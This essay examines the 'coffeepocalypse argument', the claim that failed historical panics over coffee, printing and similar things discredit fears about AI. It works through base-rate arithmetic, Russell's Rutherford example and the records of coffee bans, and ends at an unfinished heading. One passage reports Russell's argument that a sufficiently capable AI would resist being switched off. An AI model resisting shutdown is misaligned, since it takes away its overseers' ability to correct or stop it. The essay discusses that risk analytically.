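# The coffeepocalypse argument: does past panic over coffee discredit fears about AI?

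## What is the coffeepocalypse argument, and who makes it?

The coffeepocalypse argument is that people once feared coffee, and coffee turned out fine, so today's fear of artificial intelligence (AI) will come to nothing too.

Scott Alexander, an American psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, named the argument in 2024 in a post called "Desperately Trying To Fathom The Coffeepocalypse Argument". Other writers make the same argument using the novel, the railway, the bicycle or the printing press instead of coffee.

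The most important fear in this dispute is existential risk from AI, the possibility that advanced AI could cause human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. People who use the coffeepocalypse argument often shift between this fear and smaller ones. *Tech Panics, Generative AI, and the Need for Regulatory Caution* (Grady and Castro, 2023), for example, lists job losses, declining intelligence, loss of privacy, manipulation by algorithms and the end of humanity in a single sentence about what "AI doomsayers" predict. A history that reassures someone about job losses may have no bearing on the end of humanity.

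Skeptics often call the alarm over AI a moral panic, meaning widespread and disproportionate alarm about a supposed threat to society. The sociologist Stanley Cohen made the idea famous in the 1970s with a study of how British newspapers and magistrates treated two rival youth groups, the mods and the rockers. In *AI and the anatomy of a moral panic*, Picardo (2026) tests Cohen's model against AI and against older alarms, including those over novels and the video game Mortal Kombat. He writes for schools and warns them that the AI policies they write this year will outlast the panic. But anyone who calls a fear a moral panic has already judged that it exceeds the danger, and that judgment needs some support besides the label.

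In forecasting, a reference class is the set of past cases used to estimate the likely outcome of a new one, and a base rate is the share of those cases that turned out a given way. To price a policy for a nineteen-year-old driver, an insurer looks at other nineteen-year-old drivers (the reference class) and the share of them who crash in a year (the base rate). Someone who compares AI with coffee is doing a rough version of this. The reference class is something like "things people were once afraid of", and the assumed base rate is that most of them did little harm. Hardly anyone who makes the comparison states either the class or the number. The choice of class is not obvious, because coffee also belongs to classes that exclude AI, such as drinks, mild drugs and imports.

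### Jeffries's thread

Alexander wrote his post in response to a thread Daniel Jeffries posted on Twitter (now X) on 31 December 2023. Jeffries works in the AI industry, whose critics he was answering. Freethink's *Daniel Jeffries* page lists him as CEO of Kentauros AI and managing director of the AI Infrastructure Alliance, and includes his article "Technophobia has a body count". According to TWIML AI's *Daniel Jeffries* page, he was also Chief Intelligence Officer at Stability AI, but thinks of himself mainly as an author, engineer and futurist.

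Jeffries's thread is a short history of opposition to coffee, with a moral. He writes that kings and queens saw coffee houses as "breeding grounds for revolution", that religious authorities condemned coffee as an intoxicant, and that sellers of beer and wine fought it because it competed with their own products. In his account, every opponent had a throne, a moral code or a trade to protect, and all of them failed to stop coffee. It is now so ordinary that the old hostility looks comical.

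Jeffries expects AI to follow the same course as coffee. He thinks people will adopt it whatever its opponents do, and will forget the predictions of doom once it is a familiar part of life. In his view, the present fight is about power and market share, as the fight over coffee was.

His claim about power and market share resembles an argument made several years earlier by Calestous Juma, a Kenyan professor at Harvard who studied innovation. Juma wrote a book on why people resist new technologies and introduced it in the World Economic Forum article *Why do people resist new technologies?* (2016). The article opens with Bill Gates agreeing with Elon Musk that AI could be one of the biggest existential threats, and soon turns to attacks on coffee in the medieval Middle East and Europe. Drawing on cases that span 600 years, Juma finds that resistance grows when people expect a technology's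 benefits to go to a small group while the risks fall on everyone, or when they expect the risks soon and the benefits late. Power also matters in his account. He writes that Ottoman rulers opposed the printing of the Koran for nearly 400 years and slowly gave way when print began to look useful to them.

Juma and Jeffries agree that economic and political interests often lie behind talk of danger, but they draw different conclusions. The abstract of Juma (2016), *Innovation and Its Enemies*, describes the stated worries about morals, health and safety as "legitimate concerns" with deeper interests behind them. This explains why people resist an innovation but leaves open whether it is harmful. Jeffries treats the interests as a reason to expect that the worries will disappear. But a brewer who tells his customers that coffee will ruin their health could be right even though he has a good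 reason to exaggerate. His customers should give his word less weight, and they need evidence about coffee itself to judge whether the claim is true.

### Alexander's paraphrase

Alexander takes existential risk from AI seriously, and he had little patience with the thread. He linked to it with a warning that summarized its argument: people used to worry about coffee, we now know coffee is safe, and therefore AI will be safe.

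This is a fair summary of the effect Jeffries wanted. He was writing at the end of a year in which researchers and company heads had argued in public about whether AI might kill everyone, and he offered coffee as the precedent. People tell the story of coffee's triumph to make readers less worried about AI, and a reader who is told that the predictions of doom will fade will naturally conclude that they are false.

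It is less fair as a summary of what Jeffries wrote. The thread contains little about safety. Jeffries mostly predicts that people will use AI and stop being afraid of it, and neither implies that AI is safe. Tobacco shows this most clearly. James I of England denounced it in print in 1604, but his subjects went on smoking, and over the next three centuries the habit spread across most of the world. Like coffee, tobacco became popular despite early opposition, but it killed a great many of the people who used it, and for much of that time few of them were afraid of it.

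Most people who worry about existential risk from AI already expect companies, armies and governments to adopt it eagerly, as Jeffries predicts, and that expectation is a large part of why they worry. Jeffries also predicts that the fear will fade, but fears can fade because someone dealt with the danger or because people got used to it, as well as because the danger proved imaginary. When the feared danger is extinction, the prediction also assumes that people will survive. Jeffries may well be right about that, but the history of coffee is not evidence that they will.

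A defender of Jeffries could therefore object, with some justification, that Alexander attacked a claim the thread does not make. But if the thread is only about adoption and attitudes, it gives no reason to dismiss existential risk. To give one, it would need another premise, roughly that people do not in the long run embrace things that seriously harm them, and the defender would have to reconcile that premise with the widespread use of tobacco.

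### Other versions

Jeffries did not invent this way of arguing. Alexander writes that he has often met it, usually with overpopulation or global cooling in place of coffee. Neither is a technology, so it is hard to say what class of cases his opponents have in mind.

The best-known scientist to argue this way is Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award, the highest honor in computing, and led AI research at Meta for years. A blogger later credited LeCun with the coffee comparison itself but did not quote him. LeCun's use of other examples is better documented. At the Munk Debate on AI in Toronto in June 2023, he reminded the audience that Socrates had opposed writing because it would weaken memory, and that the Catholic Church had opposed the printing press. His opponent Yoshua Bengio, another Turing Award winner, objected that AI is unprecedented because it could design and produce improved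 copies of itself. LeCun replied that people had said the same about computers fifty years earlier, and that people had once believed train passengers would be unable to breathe at 50 kilometers an hour.

The computer is a much better example than coffee, because it is the same kind of machine as AI and, on LeCun's account, provoked the same fear. But the example is less reassuring than it seems, because the AI systems that worried Bengio descend from those early computers, so the warning of fifty years ago may have been early rather than mistaken.

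LeCun also pointed the audience to the Pessimists Archive, a project that collects newspaper clippings of failed predictions about new technologies. HumanProgress has published a transcript of the project's podcast episode on coffee. In it, the host, Jason Feifer, describes how Charles II moved to ban London's coffee houses in 1675, and says such scuffles were far from unique. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen began with the myth of Prometheus, who stole fire from the gods, in his 2023 essay "Why AI Will Save the World". He argued that the fear of being destroyed by our own inventions is an old cultural habit that stirs up emotion and crowds out analysis.

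In May 2023, Grady and Castro of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank in Washington, turned the argument into advice for lawmakers. They claim that fears about new technologies follow a "Tech Panic Cycle" with four stages. In "Trusting Beginnings", few people know the technology and few fear it, until alarmists start to warn of imaginary harms. In "Rising Panic", journalists, politicians and threatened industries spread the warnings, and the most outrageous claims crowd out the rest. "Deflating Fears" begins when the public adopts the technology and finds it useful. In "Moving On", people ridicule the old fears, and the alarmists turn to something newer. Grady and Castro placed generative AI, which produces text, images and music on request, in the stage of rising panic. They asked policymakers to put any new rules aimed directly at it on hold until the hysteria passed.

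The history behind the argument covers much more than coffee. Its examples about recorded sound start in 1878, when the New York Times suggested that something ought to be done to Thomas Edison with "a hemp rope" because his phonograph would make people afraid to speak freely at home. By the 1920s, newspapers were blaming jazz, which records had brought into homes, for suicides and a murder, and a physician at Heidelberg blamed the jazz age for tooth decay. In 1942, the American musicians' union banned its members from making recordings. A poll found that 73 percent of Americans wanted legal action against the union, which eventually ended the ban in return for royalties.

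Grady and Castro improve on Jeffries by offering several cases instead of one and by describing how fear fades as a technology becomes familiar. Yet all their main cases (printed books, recorded sound and motion pictures) come from what they call the creative sector, where the fears were about morals, taste and musicians' wages, not human extinction. They also build the outcome into the cycle. They begin their account of the last stage by stating that the "tech apocalypse never arrives", so a technology whose critics turned out to be right could not complete the cycle or appear among the examples.

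The argument was still in regular use in the autumn of 2026. Marie Boran's column for the Irish site TechCentral.ie, *Don't panic! It's always been like this!* (2026), is a particularly clear example. Boran cites "Frankenfoods", the nickname for genetically modified crops; "bicycle face", an affliction that Victorians expected women to get from cycling; and newspaper warnings in the 1940s that the first electronic computers would reduce humanity to "degenerate serfs". She also cites grey goo, the scenario in which tiny self-copying machines consume all life on Earth. The nanotechnology pioneer Eric Drexler sketched it in two paragraphs of a 1986 book and by 2004 wished he had never coined the phrase. Like Jeffries, Boran forecasts that the fear of AI will fade, but she adds a date, predicting that by the mid-2050s columnists will look back on our decade's "Great AI Panic".

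She is more careful than he is, though. She thinks worrying about jobs is reasonable, and she concedes that the loudest warnings now come from the people who build AI, which she calls a genuinely new development. This fits the coffee story badly, because there the alarm came from coffee's rivals, not the merchants who sold it. Boran notes the difference but holds that the historical pattern still stands.

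The journalist George Pitcher writes in *AI alarmism is all too human* (2026) that whenever AI drops out of the news, somebody from the industry announces that it will kill us all, because attention brings investment. That may be true of some executives, but it weakens the appeal to motives. If self-interest can explain why both competitors and sellers raise alarms, then its presence does little to distinguish false alarms from true ones.

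Schlott (2026), at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, makes a broader claim. *Artificial Intelligence Is Scary* argues that history shows technology makes lives better, not worse, and recommends this lesson as a guide to times that feel unprecedented. LeCun, who has since left Meta, has not softened his position. In Axios' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age* (2026), he calls the fear of extinction wrong and "extremely destructive", and says that talk of doom is already harming teenagers' mental health.

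Alexander asked his readers why intelligent people find this argument convincing, and he insisted that the question was not rhetorical. He could not see how anyone could learn much about one fear from the fact that another was unfounded, and he suspected that he was missing something. The people who make the argument include a Turing Award winner and several people who study technology professionally. They are unlikely to think that the harmlessness of coffee proves AI harmless, so they probably rely on a further premise that they seldom state.

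## What can one false alarm prove?

In his Astral Codex Ten post, Alexander parodies the argument: somebody once thought that halibut were not fish, and that person was wrong, therefore AI is also a kind of fish. The coffee argument has the same form. Somebody once thought that coffee would cause lots of problems, and that person was wrong, therefore AI won't cause lots of problems. Nobody would take the halibut version seriously, so Alexander tries to supply the unstated premise that would make the coffee version more convincing.

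The coffee argument also implies that the two cases are alike. Halibut have nothing to do with AI, but coffee and AI both frightened people when they were new. A single case can prove a great deal about a class whose members are alike in the relevant way. One piece of copper that conducts electricity is good evidence that the next piece will too. But some past alarms were true and others false, so one example is weak evidence about the next. A defender of the coffee argument therefore has to explain what coffee and AI have in common that makes the alarm false in both cases.

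### Two premises that Alexander rejects

The defender might mean that most technologies don't go wrong. Alexander objects that overpopulation and global cooling, the usual examples, are not technologies. This objection is weak because it doesn't apply to someone who cites only coffee and railways. One reader of Astral Codex Ten defended the premise, arguing that most dire warnings about new technologies came to nothing, so a person should start by thinking that AI almost certainly won't kill everyone, and then look at the evidence about AI. That is reasonable if the record is as the reader describes it, but then the evidence for the starting view is the whole record, and coffee is only one case in it.

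The defender might instead mean that predictions of the end of the world have always failed. Alexander replies that the people who warned about overpopulation and global cooling expected many deaths rather than human extinction, and that mass death has often happened, as in the Black Death and the Second World War. This premise also doesn't explain why coffee is the example, since few people expected it to end the world. And however high the risk of extinction had been, there would be no record of a correct prediction of it, because nobody would have survived to write it down. Another reader suggested counting near misses instead, as risk analysts do for rare disasters, but doubted that anything is similar enough to an AI catastrophe to provide useful data.

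### Existence proof, heuristic or evidence

Perhaps people who tell the coffee story only want to show that an alarm can be false. That would make the story an existence proof, a single example showing that something is possible. Alexander compares this to telling someone who doubts that their lottery ticket will win about a person who won. The example shouldn't change their mind or even make them more humble. He adds that existence proofs refute only complete certainty, and few people are completely certain about AI. Even people who are nearly certain don't usually base their view on the assumption that alarms are always right. They rely on arguments about AI that the history of coffee doesn't contradict.

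Alexander then considers coffee as a way to trigger a rule of thumb. The listener hears about coffee, remembers the panics over marijuana and violent video games, and concludes that people very often worry about nothing. Alexander objects that the listener could just as easily remember tobacco, leaded gasoline and OxyContin, which did great harm before people worried enough about them. To use the rule, a skeptic would have to show that needless panics are more common than ignored dangers. Alexander thinks nobody has done this, and suspects it may be impossible.

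People have already raised the alarm about AI, so a better comparison would use the share of past alarms that were false. That count should leave out dangers that nobody noticed and include, as true alarms, dangers that some people warned about and others ignored. Counting from memory is unreliable because, as a reader pointed out, people often remember a disaster that experts prevented as one that experts wrongly predicted.

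Other readers argued over whether people who fear AI are simply too afraid of new things. One thought the coffee story should make everyone lower their estimate of the risk from new developments. Another replied that this would count against people who worry about AI only if they were also overcautious about other technologies, and that most of them are enthusiastic about nearly all of those. A third answered that in 2019 OpenAI held back its language model GPT-2 as too dangerous to release, and that far more capable models later became freely available. This is a better example than coffee because it involves AI, but it is still a single case.

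Finally, the coffee panic might be one small piece of evidence among many. Alexander compares this use of it to the claim that Russia will win its war with Ukraine because it has good tanks. Good tanks don't prove that Russia will win, but any case for a Russian victory has to consist of facts like this one. A writer can fairly devote an article to tanks without covering the rest of the war.

At first he thinks the comparison fails, because hearing about good tanks should change your mind a little, whereas everybody already knew that some past worry had come to nothing. Then he notices that the tank example has the same problem. If a hundred things matter in a war and the two sides are fairly evenly matched, Russia is bound to be better at some of them, so you already knew that a supporter of Russia could name one. He concludes that you learn almost nothing from the example if the speaker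 went looking for facts that favor Russia, and a little if the speaker came across it by chance.

### The arithmetic of selected examples

For example, suppose you think it equally likely that 90 percent or 50 percent of past alarms were false. The next alarm has a 10 percent chance of being true in the first case and a 50 percent chance in the second. Your estimate before you hear about coffee is the average, 30 percent.

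Now suppose someone draws one past alarm at random, and it turns out to be false. That result is more likely if 90 percent of alarms are false than if 50 percent are, so the chance that the 90 percent figure is right rises from 50 percent to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.25), or about 64 percent. The chance that the next alarm is true is then 0.64 × 10 percent plus 0.36 × 50 percent, or about 24 percent.

But suppose the person searched the record until they found a false alarm. They would have found one whether 90 percent of alarms were false or only half, so finding it doesn't favor either figure, and your estimate stays at 30 percent.

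| What you learn | Chance that the next alarm is true |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 30% |
| One false alarm, drawn at random | 24% |
| Ten false alarms in a row, drawn at random | 10% |
| One true alarm, drawn at random | 43% |
| Ten false alarms, found by searching for them | 30% |

The last row assumes that the record is long enough to contain ten false alarms either way. If it is, a long list of failed predictions is no stronger evidence than a single one when its compiler was looking for failures. The same applies to Alexander's list of ignored dangers, which he also compiled to make a point. His list shows that both kinds of case exist, but not which is more common.

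Alexander doubts that even a fairly chosen example of a past alarm would matter much, because we usually have far better evidence about whether a particular thing is dangerous. Identifying a mushroom is a better way to find out whether it is poisonous than asking how often people have been wrong about mushrooms.

### Russell's example of Rutherford and Szilard

When Alexander can't understand how anyone could believe something, he checks whether he believes something similar himself. This time he remembered an argument by Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who wrote the leading textbook on AI and takes existential risk seriously. Russell (2014) recalled in *Of myths and moonshine* that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of atomic power on 11 September 1933, and that Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction the next day. In a chain reaction, a neutron splits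 an atom, which releases more neutrons, which split more atoms.

Alexander had liked this as a warning against being too sure that superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) is impossible. He now saw that an opponent could restate it as the claim that superintelligent AI is possible because at least one thing was possible, which looks a lot like the coffee argument.

Rutherford was also talking about atomic energy as a source of power, though Alexander writes that he declared chain reactions impossible. According to *Atomic Transmutation* (1933), a report in *Nature* five days after the speech, he warned people who hoped for power from atoms that "such expectations are the merest moonshine." In the words his biographer later printed, he thought scientists were "not likely ever to be able" to control atomic energy well enough for it to have commercial value. He was confident, but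 he didn't quite rule it out.

The date of Szilard's idea is uncertain too. The historian Richard Rhodes, quoted in Scientific American's *Leo Szilárd, a traffic light and a slice of nuclear history*, places it on 12 September, as Szilard waited to cross a London street. But the historian Lisa Jardine explains in *A Point of View* that Szilard told the story in two ways. In one version the idea came to him as soon as he read about the speech in the newspaper, while in the other it came in early October, after he had brooded on the speech for weeks. Jardine finds October more plausible, partly because Szilard said that a heavy cold had kept him from attending the speech, but she admits that she is guessing.

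And Szilard had only part of the answer, because he needed an element that would release two neutrons for each one it absorbed and didn't know of one. He suspected beryllium, but it didn't work. According to Bernstein (1987), in *Leo Szilard*, Szilard's idea came five years before the discovery of fission and nine years before the first self-sustaining chain reaction. So the famous gap of less than a day, if there was one, was between a dismissal and an idea, not a working reactor.

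Russell's point still holds despite these corrections, since Rutherford was wrong about his own subject whichever date is right. But as evidence that superintelligence is possible, the example is no better than coffee. Russell chose it because it suited his case, and an opponent could answer with perpetual motion, which experts correctly called impossible. Alexander had argued in a similar way himself. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2020), from his earlier blog, opens with Arthur C. Clarke's law that a distinguished but elderly scientist who calls something impossible is very probably wrong. Alexander cited the law in support of Russell's book and said he was only half joking. The law is a claim about how often such scientists are wrong, but it comes with no count of them.

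Russell's example is better than coffee for the narrower purpose of answering people who rely on an expert's word. He used it against the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who had suggested that dangerous AI was centuries away. Five years later, in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, Russell complained that a group of AI researchers had written in a report that superhuman robots were probably not even possible, without giving any argument or evidence. If the only reason to believe a claim is that eminent people make it, it matters that someone as eminent as Rutherford could be so wrong.

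Russell used the example only to make this point, and wrote that it did not prove AI would end the world. In the 2019 article he also mocked a closely related argument, that nobody needs to worry about superhuman AI because calculators are superhuman at arithmetic and never took over the world.

### The readers' best repair

One of Alexander's readers defended Russell's example in this way and saw that the same defense would work for coffee. "It's a social argument!" the reader wrote on Astral Codex Ten. On this view, the coffee story is a reply to the claim that AI must be dangerous because important people say so, not to the claim that AI is dangerous. Many people can't judge the technical arguments and have to rely on reports that experts are worried, so it is useful for them to learn that important people have also worried about harmless things.

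Suppose there are 2,000 new technologies, and 5 percent of them, or 100, are seriously dangerous. People raise the alarm for 95 of the dangerous ones. If they also raise it for 10 percent of the 1,900 safe ones, there are 190 false alarms. Someone who hears an alarm and knows nothing else should then put the chance of serious danger at 95 in 285, or 33 percent. But if people raise the alarm for 80 percent of the safe ones, there are 1,520 false alarms, and the chance is 95 in 1,615, or about 6 percent. In that case, hearing an alarm barely changes the estimate, which was 5 percent to begin with.

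As the reader describes the effect, you start out thinking that disaster is unlikely, become worried when you hear that experts are worried, then learn how often such people worry about nothing and go back to roughly where you started. Another reader objected that important people have also often been right. The first replied that this changes little. The arithmetic supports this reply, because the calculation already includes the assumption that people notice 95 percent of real dangers, and more examples of correct warnings only confirm that high figure.

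Ignored dangers, like those on Alexander's list, even strengthen the skeptic's case here. If people raised the alarm about only half of the dangerous technologies but 80 percent of the safe ones, an alarm would lower the chance of danger to about 3 percent. Alarm would then be weak evidence of safety. That is hard to believe, which is a good reason to doubt that people raise the alarm about so many safe technologies.

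Repairing the argument requires knowing how often harmless things cause panic, and coffee alone can't establish that. One reader, making the best case for the coffee story without believing it, argued that coffee is so obviously harmless that if people panicked about it, they will panic about anything. But one panic over a harmless drink doesn't show that most harmless things cause panic. Someone who searched history for the silliest panic would have found something like coffee anyway.

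The rate also depends on who raises the alarm. In Jeffries's account, the people who feared coffee were kings, clergymen and sellers of beer and wine. The AI researcher Oren Etzioni said that people have been scared of every new technology because they didn't understand it. Russell replied by listing people who had raised concerns about AI, including Alan Turing and Marvin Minsky, two of the field's founders. Experts like these can be wrong, as Rutherford was, but the mistakes of kings and beer sellers are a poor guide to how often experts are wrong.

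Even if the skeptic has the rate right, the repair removes only the evidence that comes from other people's worry. It doesn't weaken direct arguments about AI. Russell argues, for example, that engineers build AI systems to pursue fixed objectives, that nobody can specify those objectives completely, and that a sufficiently capable system would resist being switched off because it couldn't achieve its objective if it were off. This argument may contain a mistake, but the history of coffee wouldn't reveal it. Suppose you examine such arguments and find evidence that is four times as likely if AI is dangerous as if it is safe. That evidence multiplies the odds of danger by four, whatever your initial estimate. If you started at 33 percent, you should now be at 67 percent. If the coffee story had brought you down to 6 percent, you should now be at 20 percent.

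### Epistemic learned helplessness

Many people can't usefully examine such arguments, and another reader used an old idea of Alexander's to defend the coffee story on their behalf. *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (Scott, 2013), which Alexander signed as Scott, begins with a complaint from a friend in business, who couldn't find employees with the basic skill of accepting a conclusion when the argument for it is valid. Alexander came to think that lacking this skill is often sensible.

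Alexander's example was Immanuel Velikovsky, who wrote an elaborate and mistaken revision of ancient history. When Alexander read Velikovsky as a young man, the case seemed obviously correct. The rebuttals then seemed just as obviously correct, and the rebuttals to the rebuttals convinced him again. If a skilled writer could convince you of a false argument as easily as a true one, being convinced is no evidence that the argument is true. It is better to admit this and keep your old opinion. The name comes from learned helplessness, the psychological term for giving up after repeated failures.

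The reader applied this to AI. Someone hears a long, impressive argument that AI will destroy the world and an equally impressive argument that it won't, and can't find the mistake in either. They look for other information and remember that many people have predicted the end of the world and it hasn't ended, so they decide the stranger conclusion is probably wrong. The reader suggested that the coffee argument is this reasoning shortened to a sentence or two.

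This is the best defense of the coffee argument because it applies to the direct arguments, which the repair could not address. For someone who can't tell good arguments about AI from bad ones, the evidence now multiplies the odds by about one instead of four, so a probability of 6 percent stays at 6 percent.

This defense excuses only listeners who can't follow the debate, not someone like LeCun, who can and who owes his audience an answer to the arguments themselves. It also gives no one a reason to think the arguments are wrong. Listeners who can't judge the arguments should be equally wary of confident stories about the history of technology, which they are probably no better able to check.

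But the same policy would also dismiss true warnings. In the example with 1,615 alarms, someone who ignores every alarm will be right 1,520 times, or 94 percent of the time, and will miss all 95 real dangers. Whether that is a good record depends on how much harm a miss could do. It would be fine for rumors about food additives, but terrible if a single miss could kill everyone.

Leo Szilard met this kind of dismissal when he tried, through a colleague, Isidor Rabi, to interest the physicist Enrico Fermi in chain reactions. *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, a page on If Anyone Builds It, the website for a 2025 book that warns of human extinction from AI, recounts that Fermi first answered "Nuts!" He explained that he meant there was only a remote possibility, and when Rabi asked how remote, he said 10 percent. Rabi replied that 10 percent is not remote if people may die of it.

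In August 1939, Albert Einstein signed a letter, drafted mainly by Leo Szilard, warning President Roosevelt that a chain reaction in uranium could lead to extremely powerful bombs, and that Germany might already be working on one. Roosevelt was not a physicist and couldn't judge the argument himself. As Jardine relates, the government set up a committee to pursue the matter, though Roosevelt could have dismissed the warning because earlier wonder weapons had come to nothing. A lawmaker who hears warnings about AI is in much the same position, and can also consult people who are able to judge them.

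## Were the past fears about coffee and other things false?

The coffeepocalypse argument only works if coffee's critics were wrong. But the critics made predictions about both health and politics, and not all of those predictions failed.

### Mecca, 1511

In 1511 Kha'ir Beg, the official who supervised the markets of Mecca, came across some men drinking coffee at night near the mosque. He called a meeting of religious scholars, who readily condemned such gatherings but wanted medical advice about the drink. Two physicians testified that it was harmful, so Kha'ir Beg banned it, and his men burned coffee in the streets. The sultan in Cairo then lifted the ban on the drink but forbade the gatherings.

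Most of what we know about the ban comes from al-Jaziri, who wrote a defense of coffee around 1558, almost fifty years later, and so had a reason to make the ban look foolish. The historian Ralph Hattox concluded that coffee's opponents in the region worried less about the drink than about what people did while they drank it, such as gambling and criticizing the government. The physicians were mostly wrong about coffee, but the officials who disliked the gatherings were not making a medical claim.

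### London, 1675

In *A Proclamation for the Suppression of Coffee-Houses*, Charles II ordered every coffee house in England and Wales to stop serving after 10 January 1676. He complained that tradesmen wasted time there when they should have been working, and that "disaffected persons" met there and spread false reports about his government. He also banned the sale of chocolate, sherbet and tea for drinking on the premises, which suggests that he objected to the coffee houses rather than to coffee itself.

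The king's order is dated 29 December 1675, though an account reproduced in Marshall's *London Coffe Houses* (2016) puts the signing on the 23rd. The historian Markman Ellis notes that the scientist Robert Hooke discussed the order with three strangers in Jonathan's Coffee-house on the evening of the 30th. Ellis also quotes a newsletter of 1 January that described London as "in a mutinous condition" over the coffee houses. The king backed down on 8 January, two days before the ban was to begin, and issued *An additional proclamation concerning coffee-houses*, which moved the deadline to 24 June. Marshall reports that no closures followed.

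The king was probably wrong about the tradesmen. Stockbrokers later did most of their business at Jonathan's coffee house, and the insurance market Lloyd's of London grew out of another. He had better grounds for complaining about political talk. Cowan (2004), in *The Rise of the Coffeehouse Reconsidered*, explains that people strongly associated coffee houses with seditious rumors and opponents of the government, and that James II, Charles's successor, also tried hard to control what people said there. In the early eighteenth century, the royalist Roger North was still complaining that people learned sedition, treason and atheism in coffee houses.

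### Did coffee houses cause revolutions?

In a footnote to his Astral Codex Ten post, Alexander adds that the coffee argument is wrong even about coffee. He writes that the kings in Jeffries's thread were right to fear revolution, because organizing in coffee houses contributed to the Glorious Revolution of 1688, which removed James II, and to the French Revolution of 1789.

The evidence for this is weaker than Alexander suggests. Historians agree that people talked politics in English coffee houses and that the government hated it, but they disagree about how much the talk mattered. In Cowan's survey of the literature, older Whig historians, who told English history as the progress of liberty, treated the survival of the coffee houses as a victory over royal tyranny. The philosopher Jürgen Habermas later made the coffee house a model of his "public sphere", where people of any rank could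 debate as equals. John Brewer calls the coffee houses centers of opposition to the crown. Other historians give them hardly any political role and stress the court and the pulpit instead.

Cowan thinks the coffee houses survived because they fitted into the existing order. Local magistrates had licensed them, and even the king could not easily override the licensing system. The historian Steven Shapin describes Cowan's later book on coffee as systematically skeptical of Habermas's claims.

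Even the historians who think coffee houses changed political life mostly describe a slow change in how people argued, not the overthrow of a king. In 1688 William of Orange invaded England with an army, at the invitation of seven prominent Englishmen, and many of James II's officers joined him. Coffee houses helped to spread the news, but supporters of the crown met in them too, and it is hard to show that James would have kept his throne if there had been no coffee houses.

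Coffeehouses have a more direct link to the French Revolution. On 12 July 1789 the journalist Camille Desmoulins climbed onto a table outside the Café de Foy in Paris and called the crowd to arms, and two days later Parisians stormed the Bastille. But the French state was nearly bankrupt, bread was very expensive, and the king was losing a struggle with the new National Assembly, so an angry crowd could have gathered somewhere else.

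The rulers' opponents did use coffee houses, and Alexander is right that the rulers' fear was not stupid. But he goes too far if he means that history confirmed the fear, because "contributed to" is a weak claim that one could also make about printing presses, taverns and churches.

### Coffee and cancer

People have worried about coffee and health for centuries, but some famous examples are doubtful. In *The Women's Petition Against Coffee*, a 1674 London pamphlet, the supposed petitioners complain that coffee has made their husbands impotent. Historians generally read it as satire, so it is poor evidence of what anyone feared.

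The modern scares are better documented. In March 1981 Brian MacMahon and his colleagues at Harvard compared 369 patients who had pancreatic cancer with 644 other patients. They estimated that people who drank three or more cups of coffee a day had 2.7 times the risk of people who drank none. Critics pointed out that many patients in the comparison group had digestive illnesses and might have cut down on coffee as a result, which would have made the cancer patients' coffee drinking look unusually high. In 1986 the same researchers reported that a second study had not confirmed the pattern.

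In 1991 the World Health Organization's cancer agency, the International Agency for Research on Cancer, classified coffee as possibly carcinogenic because of limited evidence linking it to bladder cancer. It withdrew that classification in 2016, after a panel reviewed more than 1,000 studies and found no consistent link. The panel also found signs that coffee drinkers get less liver and womb cancer.

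The pancreatic cancer study was a false alarm, as far as anyone can tell. The 1991 classification is harder to call true or false, because the agency had only said "possibly", and it rates the strength of the evidence rather than the size of the danger. In 2016 the agency moved coffee to the category for things it cannot classify, which did not mean it had declared coffee safe. It also warned that very hot drinks of any kind probably cause cancer of the esophagus.

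As far as the evidence goes, coffee did turn out fine with respect to cancer. It is less clear that it turned out fine politically, and the answer also depends on whose side you take, since a king who lost his throne would have disagreed.

### "The Doomers Were Right"

The blogger who credited LeCun with the coffee comparison, algon33, took this idea much further in October 2025 in a post called "The Doomers Were Right". The post lists changes that critics correctly predicted. Machines put textile workers out of work, books made people worse at memorizing, and divorce became far more common once it was easier and less shameful. The post also claims that television and the internet destroyed people's ability to read complex works.

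Some of these claims are stronger than others, and algon33 offers little evidence for any of them. Power looms certainly ruined many handloom weavers. The claim about reading is much harder to establish, and the post's version of the coffee house story has the same weakness as Alexander's.

Still, algon33 points out that the critics were often making two claims, that a change would happen and that it would be terrible. The usual lists of failed predictions leave this out. Later generations grew up with the change and judged the second claim by their own values. Few people today mind that they can't recite an epic poem, but an ancient Greek might mind very much, and might also think it sad that we seldom sing together for entertainment.

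algon33 concedes that the critics exaggerated. Books, looms and coffee shops did not bring all the dangers that people warned of, and they brought large benefits, so that on balance algon33 thinks they were worth it. Coffee shops caused some of the social destruction that people feared, but less than they expected.

If this is right, the number of false alarms depends on whether we include warnings about changes that happened but that we don't regret. Many old warnings look accurate about what would happen but silly in treating it as something to regret. Warnings about illness and death are easier to judge, because people still think outcomes like lung cancer are bad.

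### Has anyone counted?

Alexander thought that nobody had compared the number of needless panics with the number of ignored dangers. The best-known attempt at something similar came from researchers defending the precautionary principle, the idea that governments should sometimes act against a possible danger before they have proof of it. Critics of the principle say it leads to a great many false alarms.

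For *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (2007), Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner searched the literature and interviewed experts for examples of such false alarms. They found 88 and checked each one against later science. *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter by Hansen and Tickner for the European Environment Agency, lists all 88 with a verdict on each. The totals for each verdict are as follows.

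| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Damage to the ozone layer |
| Unresolved | 32 | Mobile phones |
| Alarm without regulation | 11 | Coffee and pancreatic cancer |
| Critics defined the risk too narrowly | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk would increase another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False positive | 4 | Saccharin |

The four false positives are an odd collection:

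- **Swine flu.** In 1976 President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole American population against a flu strain that had killed one soldier. About 40 million people had the vaccine before officials stopped the program over reports of a rare nerve disease. The epidemic never came.
- **Saccharin.** In 1977 the United States required a cancer warning on this sweetener because it caused bladder cancer in rats. Scientists later found that it does not affect people in the same way.
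- **Southern corn leaf blight.** In 1971 the Department of Agriculture had farmers plant extra corn because it expected this plant disease to destroy much of the harvest. The disease returned but did far less damage than it had the year before.
- **Food irradiation.** American regulators were slow to allow the use of radiation to kill germs in food, despite good evidence that the food was safe to eat.

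Hansen and Tickner don't think the officials were foolish even in these cases. For example, new flu strains had always led to major epidemics, and nobody could have known in 1977 that the result in rats would not apply to people.

### Why 4 in 88 is not a base rate

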